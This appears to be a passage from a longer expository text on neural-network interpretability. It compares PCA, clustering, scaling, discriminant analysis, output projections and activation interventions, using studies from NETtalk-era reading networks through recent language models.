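Current researchers use PCA in much the same way on language models, and often find circles and curves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the names of the months lie on a circle and historical years on an open curve. In English text, how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the time between them. If similarity depends only on distance in this way, PCA must give waves. For similarities that fall off exponentially, over a distance $\sigma$, the amplitude of a wave with frequency $k_n$ is

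$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

At high frequencies the variance $a_n^2$ falls as $1/k_n^2$, just as it does for a random walk.

The mathematics is therefore nearly the same as for Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's curves, but the interpretation differs. The circle of months reflects a real regularity of the text. To test its robustness, Karkada and colleagues excluded "May" and deleted all counts of the other months occurring together. Word vectors calculated from the remaining counts still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry enough information to restore the order, while number words from "one" to "seventeen" do not carry enough to do so. An arch or circle can thus be good evidence that one quantity, such as time, organises the data. Its bends and ripples add little to that evidence, because they follow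 from the smoothness.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, also tested whether a model uses such a curve. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier language model from Anthropic, determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as numbered words and word fragments, with no image of the page, so it has to keep count of the characters. They reformatted prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a helix-like curve in the first three components.

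They recognised that ripples could arise from having few dimensions. In a toy model, they placed points around a circle so that each was similar only to its neighbours, which requires many dimensions, and then kept only the five main ones. The curve rippled, and points further apart became alternately dissimilar and similar. The same alternation appeared in the similarities between the actual model's average vectors, which do not depend on any plot, so the toy result does not mean that their plot created the ripples. On their account, the model has to fit many counts into a small part of its space, and ripples are an efficient way to keep neighbouring counts distinct.

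Two interventions tested whether the model relied on these dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues first removed the main components from the vectors in one early layer. Predictions became much worse where a line break was due and changed little elsewhere, and removing random directions did not have this effect. They then took a text whose last line was 42 characters long and changed the count that the model perceived. If $\mu_c$ is the average vector for count $c$, the new vector was

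$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c .$$

Making this change within the six components was enough to alter whether the model started a new line.

This shows that the six-dimensional space matters, but not that the model uses the shape of the curve in it. Some evidence about the shape comes from one of the model's attention heads, which compares the current count with the width of previous lines. In the model's ordinary vectors, the directions for a count and for the matching width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. The head rotates them so that a count aligns with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1, and it therefore responds when the line is nearly full. Such a rotation needs at least two dimensions, so a straight scale of counts would not have been enough. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

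The helix is a curve through averages, so individual states can lie off it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) projected the states for individual words and word fragments onto a fixed helix. Widening the range of counts to 20–300 sharply reduced the fit, to an $R^2$ of 0.18 for a model without further training.

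## Which differences the network uses

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a language model depends on six particular dimensions by changing its activations in those dimensions. Cluster analysis and PCA, as researchers used them in the 1980s and 1990s, do not include such a test. Both methods also ignore the output weights, which can make a small difference between two hidden states matter more than a large one.

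In the earlier example, two hidden units feed an output unit through weights of +10 and −10. Their states vary most in a direction at right angles to the vector of these weights.

| Pair of hidden states | Distance | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.28 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| (0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.88 |
| (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) | 0.85 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

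Clustering first merges the two states with the most different outputs, and the two states with identical outputs are the farthest apart. For PCA, one can calculate how much each component matters. If $w$ is the list of output weights, the sum that reaches the output unit has the variance

$$w^\top S\,w=\sum_k \lambda_k\,(w\cdot v_k)^2 .$$

PCA ranks components by $\lambda_k$ alone, so it places the first component ($\lambda_1=0.09$) above the second ($\lambda_2=0.01$). But the second accounts for the entire variance of 2, since $(w\cdot v_2)^2=200$ and $w\cdot v_1=0$.

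In a simple recurrent network, a difference in hidden-unit activity that doesn't affect the current prediction can still affect a later one, so the output weights alone are not enough to determine which differences the network uses.

### Four methods on one reading network

Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, compared four methods on the hidden activations of the 300-unit network derived from NETtalk. The network read 2,998 one-syllable words through a 13-letter window, with local codes for letters and phonemes. The training procedure tried every possible alignment of a word's letters and phonemes and used the one closest to the network's current output, so nobody had to align them in advance. The network learned all the words, including irregular ones such as "give" and "pint", and pronounced 98.8% of 166 invented words correctly.

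Irregular words are a good test of the methods. The network pronounces "give" with a short i, so its hidden state for that word must lie on the short-i side of the boundary set by the output weights. A method that groups "give" with the long-i words fails to show the difference that determines the output.

The cluster tree of average hidden-unit states for 65 letter-sound pairs looked sensible, with vowels, consonants and silent letters largely in separate groups. But when 72 individual words with the letter i were clustered, "give" was grouped with "gibe", "pint" with "tint", and the family of "find", "kind" and "mind" with the short vowels. The averages could also mislead. For words with the letter o, Bullinaria found that the averages for different sounds seemed closer to each other than to the words they summarised. In a smaller network with 30 hidden units, words with exceptional pronunciations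 were still in the wrong clusters.

PCA gave much the same result. Two components separated the averages into vowels, consonants and silent letters, with many of the same exceptions.

Multidimensional scaling also produces a map in a few dimensions. It starts from an arrangement of the points and moves them a little at a time to make the order of the distances on the map, from the closest pair to the farthest, match the order in the full space as well as possible. The procedure can get stuck in a poor arrangement, so researchers usually try several starting positions. The table gives the rank correlation between the distances on each map and the original distances.

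| Map | 65 averages | Words with i |
|---|---|---|
| First two principal components | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Scaling, one dimension | 0.50 | |
| Scaling, two dimensions | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Scaling, three dimensions | 0.88 | |

Scaling preserved the distances better than PCA, and it tended to place the exceptions at the edge of the wrong group, near the right one. The maps became unreliable with more words. But even a perfect map would not have solved the problem, because the cluster tree used the distances in all 300 dimensions and also misplaced "give".

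### Separating groups with noise

Discriminant analysis, the fourth method, needs labels. The researcher assigns each point to a group, here long or short i, and splits the covariance matrix $S$ into a part $W$ for the spread within groups and a part $B$ for the spread between their means. The method then looks for the direction $v$ that maximises

$$\frac{v^\top B\,v}{v^\top S\,v}.$$

The ratio is 1 if each group shrinks to a single point along $v$, and 0 if the groups have the same mean.

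| Points | True groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 511 training examples | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 14,766 words and invented words | 0.83 | |

The ratio of 0.61 for random groups is about what chance produces. With two groups, the ratio equals the $R^2$ of a regression that predicts the group from the hidden units. For random labels, its average is the number of units divided by one less than the number of points, or $300/510\approx 0.59$. The true groups had a much higher ratio, but the direction found from the training words misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly.

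With 14,766 examples, the two groups overlapped. Bullinaria then adjusted the direction step by step until every example was on the correct side, which lowered the ratio to 0.73. This still did not reproduce the network's boundary, because the examples close to the dividing line were not the ones with uncertain outputs. The same adjustment also separated the training words into random groups, which is not surprising because a flat boundary in 300 dimensions can separate almost any random labelling of 511 points. In the network with 30 hidden units, the adjustment failed to separate the random groups.

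Bullinaria blamed noise in the roughly 270 units that the task did not require. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how such noise can take over. They analyse regressions that predict some quantity $f$ from a network's activations. The weight that the regression gives to a principal component is

$$\frac{\text{covariance of the component with } f}{\text{variance of the component}+\lambda/n},$$

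where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has some covariance with $f$. Without the penalty, the regression divides this accident by the component's variance, so the quietest components get the largest accidental weights. If one irrelevant component has a hundredth of another's standard deviation, its accidental weight will typically be a hundred times larger. PCA can miss a small difference that matters, and discriminant analysis can find a small difference that does not.

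### Looking along the output weights

Bullinaria's own proposal was simpler. The network has already learned one direction for each phoneme, namely the weights from the hidden layer to that phoneme's output unit. Projecting a hidden state onto them gives

$$x_j=\sum_i W_{ij}h_i-\theta_j ,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the threshold of output unit $j$. This is just the unit's input before it passes through the S-shaped function. Bullinaria plotted $x_j$ for the short i against $x_j$ for the long one, and every word, including "give" and "pint", landed in the correct region.

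Along the diagonal of this plot, the discriminant ratio was only 0.72. The network's groups were more spread out than those of discriminant analysis because training does not reward tight groups. An output unit is almost fully on whether its input is 10 or 20, so words can differ widely along this direction and still get the same answer. In the 300-unit network, the direction from discriminant analysis was 113° from the true direction, and the adjusted direction was 63° from it. With 30 hidden units, the angles were 24° and 3°. A statistical direction therefore matched the network's own well only when the network had few spare hidden units.

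Output projections cannot misplace a word, because they show the network's own answers before the final squashing. They therefore don't explain how the hidden layer separates "give" from "gibe", but they do show how close a word is to being mispronounced, which the final output largely hides. The method is easy only when a single layer of weights leads to the output and each answer has its own unit. Elman's 1991 network had another layer in between, and the original NETtalk spread each phoneme over several output units.

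Bullinaria used words' closeness to the boundary to interpret how the network learned. With small initial weights, all words start near one point, and training moves them towards their correct regions. Common words have time to move far into their regions. A word like "pint" is pulled one way by its own pronunciation and the other way by "mint" and "tint", so it crosses the boundary late and stays near it. If a weaker signal takes longer to produce a response, rare exceptions should be slow to read, which broadly agrees with experiments on people. Bullinaria warned against taking these paths too literally, because the output weights also change during training.

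Damage has a similar effect in reverse. Bullinaria multiplied all the weights by a factor below 1, which moves every hidden activation towards 0.5. The projections then drift, roughly in parallel, towards strongly negative values (the end points average −50.3, with a standard deviation of 10.2). Words near a border cross it first. These are mostly rare words with irregular pronunciations, and they tend to get the regular pronunciation instead, so "pint" rhymes with "mint". People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

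Four other kinds of damage had similar results: shrinking every weight by a constant amount, adding noise to the weights, removing random connections, and removing random hidden units. Capping the weights at a maximum value affected words so unevenly that exceptions were impaired no more than regular words. No form of damage reproduced phonological dyslexia, in which people lose the ability to read invented words. Bullinaria therefore thought the rival theory, with separate routes for regular and irregular reading, was still viable.

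Bullinaria plotted the projections after seeing how the damaged networks behaved, so the plots explain those results but did not predict them. Even so, the order in which words failed is evidence that distance from the output boundary matters. A cluster tree that places "give" among the long vowels could not have explained that order.

### Contributions to the output

Output projections add up the effects of all the hidden units. In 1989 Dennis Sanger proposed keeping these effects separate by multiplying each sending unit's activation by its outgoing weight. *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (Shultz and Elman, 1993) adapted this idea to networks whose inputs also connect directly to the outputs, where an analysis of hidden activations alone would miss what the direct connections do. These networks learn by cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time and connects every input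 and hidden unit to every output unit.

They defined the contribution of sending unit $j$ to output unit $k$, for input $i$, as

$$c_{ijk}=a_{ij}\,w_{jk}\,s_{ik},$$

where $a$ is the activation, $w$ the weight, and $s$ is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the correct output. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the correct answer. Even a small network has many contributions for every input, and many of them rise and fall together. Shultz and Elman used PCA on the correlations among them to reduce these to a few dimensions, followed by the Varimax rotation that Rosenberg had used.

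They trained three networks on each task.

| Task | Components kept | What they separated |
|---|---|---|
| Is exactly one of two numbers above 0.5? | 2 | the four combinations of high and low |
| Compare a sum with a third number | 2 | greater, less and equal |
| Compare a product with a third number | 3 to 4 | the same answers, and smaller groups by the numbers multiplied |
| Do both, with an input that gives the operation | 3 | the answers, and addition from multiplication |
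| Which of two interlocking spirals contains a point? | first two examined | opposite sectors of the spirals |

The networks had different numbers of hidden units and different loadings, but on each task the same distinctions appeared in all three. Shultz and Elman concluded that networks learn the distinctions that the training examples make available.

Some of this agreement follows necessarily from how a contribution is defined. In the comparison of sums, the correct outputs were (+, −) for "greater", (−, +) for "less" and (+, +) for "equal". Such a network has a bias unit that is always on, so that unit's contributions to the two outputs vary only with these signs. PCA on the two signs alone gives a first component that runs from "greater" to "less" with "equal" in the middle, and a second that separates "equal" from the rest. Shultz and Elman reported this pattern, and an untrained network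 would probably show it too. In the networks that did both operations, the analysis also included the input that specified which one to perform.

Shultz and Elman argued that a large activation means little if the weight is small, and that contributions take both into account. But they applied PCA to the correlations between contributions, and multiplying a variable by a positive constant does not change its correlations. Their analysis therefore kept only the signs of the weights, whereas PCA on covariances would also have kept their sizes.

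The problem with the target signs was clear in the spirals task. Each point $(x,y)$ on one spiral has a counterpart $(-x,-y)$ on the other, and the two points came out alike on the components. Shultz and Elman took this symmetry as a possible sign of the systematic thinking that Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued neural networks lacked. But the target signs automatically make the direct connections' contributions symmetric, because $(-x)\times(-1)=x\times1$, and only the symmetry of the hidden units' contributions had to come from training. Shultz and Elman noticed that the signs hid how the network told the spirals apart. They suggested leaving the signs out, since the network has no access to the correct answer while it computes its own.

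Using unsigned contributions at their full size would correctly exclude a hidden unit whose output weight is zero, but it would not solve the two-unit example. The contributions in that example are (8, −8), (2, −2), (6, −4) and (4, −6). The first component again has 90% of the variance, and along it the two contributions cancel exactly. Finding what reaches the output requires adding the contributions, as in Bullinaria's projections.

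Contributions are better suited to showing how much depends on a single connection. If one contribution is larger than the total reaching an output unit, removing it reverses the answer. In a small model that Bullinaria studied with Nick Chater, every input depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, and no input did when it had more than 150. Shultz and Elman suggested removing a hidden unit associated with a component to see whether the corresponding ability suffered, but they did not report doing so.

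### Easy features take up more room

A component's share of the variance would be a reasonable guide to its importance if networks devoted equal variance to equally useful information. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this with features designed to be equally useful. The simplest network received 32 binary digits. One output had to match the value of one digit, and another had to indicate whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining digits were irrelevant. After training, both outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs.

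A weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer was enough to compute either answer. But *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. For a feature that is present half the time, the explained variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the mean states with and without it. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that these two mean states are about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one.

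A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's output was perfect for the easy feature and at chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to exceed chance on the hard feature. Someone who saw only the plot might reasonably conclude that the network had learned to copy one digit.

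The order of learning partly explains the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. Even before training, a linear readout of the last hidden layer could identify the easy digit with at least 98% accuracy, so the network had a head start in learning it. The digit's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

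Hard features can also be computed in more ways. To check whether exactly one of two digits is 1, a network can test for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate results, which spread the variance over several directions. Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the relevant digits. With this measure, the gap disappeared in networks trained on the hard feature first.

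Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. The easier feature did not always take up more variance. In one experiment on images, shape took up more variance than colour in networks with shortcut connections between layers, although colour was easier to learn. In the simple networks, the hard feature also took up slightly more variance under some combinations of training settings.

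Given these results, the division between vowels and consonants may be at the top of NETtalk's cluster tree because it is easy to learn and applies to every letter. That would not make it more important for pronouncing "bit" than the smaller difference between the vowels of "bit" and "bet". Similarly, the rank of a principal component in Elman's analysis does not show how much his network's predictions depended on it.

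The same doubt applies to agreement between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared the distances among hidden states in different networks. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one, while networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to each other. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks had nearly the same cluster tree, which could mean that they shared the most prominent features but handled the rest differently.

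### Simplified models on new data

One can test whether a simplification has kept what matters by putting it back into the network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict distant closing brackets. To do so, the second layer compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and attends to the latest bracket still open.

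Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors either by projecting them onto a few main directions, using a method closely related to PCA, or by replacing each with the centre of its nearest cluster. They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings, then ran the altered model and compared its predictions with those of the original.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost every time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing was familiar. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing vectors with cluster centres produced a similar gap. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a version with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often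 succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the main directions captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost the finer distinctions that new cases required.

They found the same in models trained to continue Java code and tested on other programming languages. Simplifying a part of one model that helped it repeat earlier names left 75% of its predictions of those names unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java code did not produce this gap, perhaps because other clues made exact bracket matching less important.

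In contrast, forcing the attention entirely onto the best-matching bracket made the model slightly better than the original at unfamiliar depths, so that version would overstate what the network can do. In both cases, good agreement on familiar data did not reliably show whether the simplified description would hold elsewhere. Elman also calculated his components from training sentences, so a projection that keeps the main differences among those sentences could omit whatever the network needs for an unfamiliar construction.

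In larger models, a few directions can account for most of the variance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that 2 of 768 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance after an early layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Salfati then projected the activations in the middle layers onto their main principal components and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict.

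| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Errors from several layers may have built up, so a single projection might do less harm. Salfati's explanation of the result is also incomplete. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, much like the formula for the two-unit example. But Salfati measured about the same sensitivity in every direction, so importance should be as concentrated as the variance. The table is still strong evidence that the last 0.1% of the variance can matter.

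The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in recent benchmarks PCA did worse than most simple alternatives at detecting concepts in language models and steering their behaviour.

### Changing the activations

A plot can show that hidden states differ between singular and plural subjects, but not that the network uses the difference to choose a verb. Testing that requires changing the state along the direction of the difference while leaving everything else the same. Lampinen and colleagues did this in the network with the easy and the hard feature. Adding or subtracting the difference between the mean states for one feature reversed the network's answer for that feature on every test item, without affecting its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its mean states were closer together.

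Elman could have tested his second component in this way. With $c_2(t)$ as the position on that component, the changed state

$$h'_t=h_t-2\,c_2(t)\,v_2$$

is the mirror image of the original. If the component carries the number of the subject, the network should predict a plural verb after "boy who boys chase".

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran a very similar test on BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. Instead of starting from PCA, they trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural subjects, removed its direction from the data, and trained another, up to eight times. They then reversed the hidden vectors in these eight dimensions and had BERT choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". The reversal raised the share of wrong verbs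 from 8.3% to 84.6%.

The reversal matters more than the drop in accuracy because random damage might reduce the model's choices to guessing, at 50%, but would not make it consistently choose the wrong verb. Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects on words other than nouns and verbs. Changing those words' vectors within the eight dimensions did not make the words harder to predict, but the same operation in eight random dimensions increased perplexity by a factor of about 53.

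Hao and Linzen got their strongest effect by moving each vector to the opposite side and four times as far out. Such states may never occur in normal use, so a model's response to them may not show how it normally works. Smaller changes had the same kind of effect, but weaker.

Emneby and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping in values that actually occur. They looked for a direction that carries a person's year of birth in the hidden vectors of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They then replaced one person's value along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction, its answer should move towards the other person's decade.

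| Direction | Error after the swap |
|---|---|
| No swap | 13.7 |
| Ordinary regression | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to make the swap work | 6.4 |

(The error is the mean squared difference, in decades, from the other person's decade of birth.)

The ordinary regression matched the years in its data best, but changing the activations along its direction had no effect. The best penalised direction had a variance of 3.83 and largely avoided the first principal component, whose variance was 25,570. Testing a direction on new examples does not always reveal this problem. In a small transformer trained on a known random process, ordinary regression predicted new data about ten times better than the penalised version, but changing the activations along its direction did almost nothing.

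Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, includes the output in the search by looking for directions in which the activations vary and to which the output is sensitive. For a single output unit with fixed weights $w$, the method selects the direction $Sw$. In the two-unit example this is (0.1, −0.1), which points along the component that decides the answer. In six language models, Schiffman found one such axis for subject-verb agreement, and reversing it made the models treat singular subjects as plural and vice versa.

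A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Hao and Linzen point out that their method might have missed the right direction. The network may also have spare copies of the information. Schiffman trained small transformers to add numbers in a cycle, as on a clock face, and kept training them long after they had learned the task. The number of dimensions that were enough for correct answers stayed about the same, but many more had to be removed before the networks failed. In such a network, deleting one copy would have little effect even if the network normally used it.

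Even successful interventions are incomplete tests, because researchers can only change directions they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues note that if PCA, clustering or regression supplied the candidates, features with little variance may never be tested. A strong change to one feature can also mask others that normally contribute. The best safeguard they propose is to describe the network's behaviour as completely as possible and check which parts the known directions fail to explain. In the network with two features, anyone who listed both outputs would soon notice that reversing the easy feature never changed the second output.
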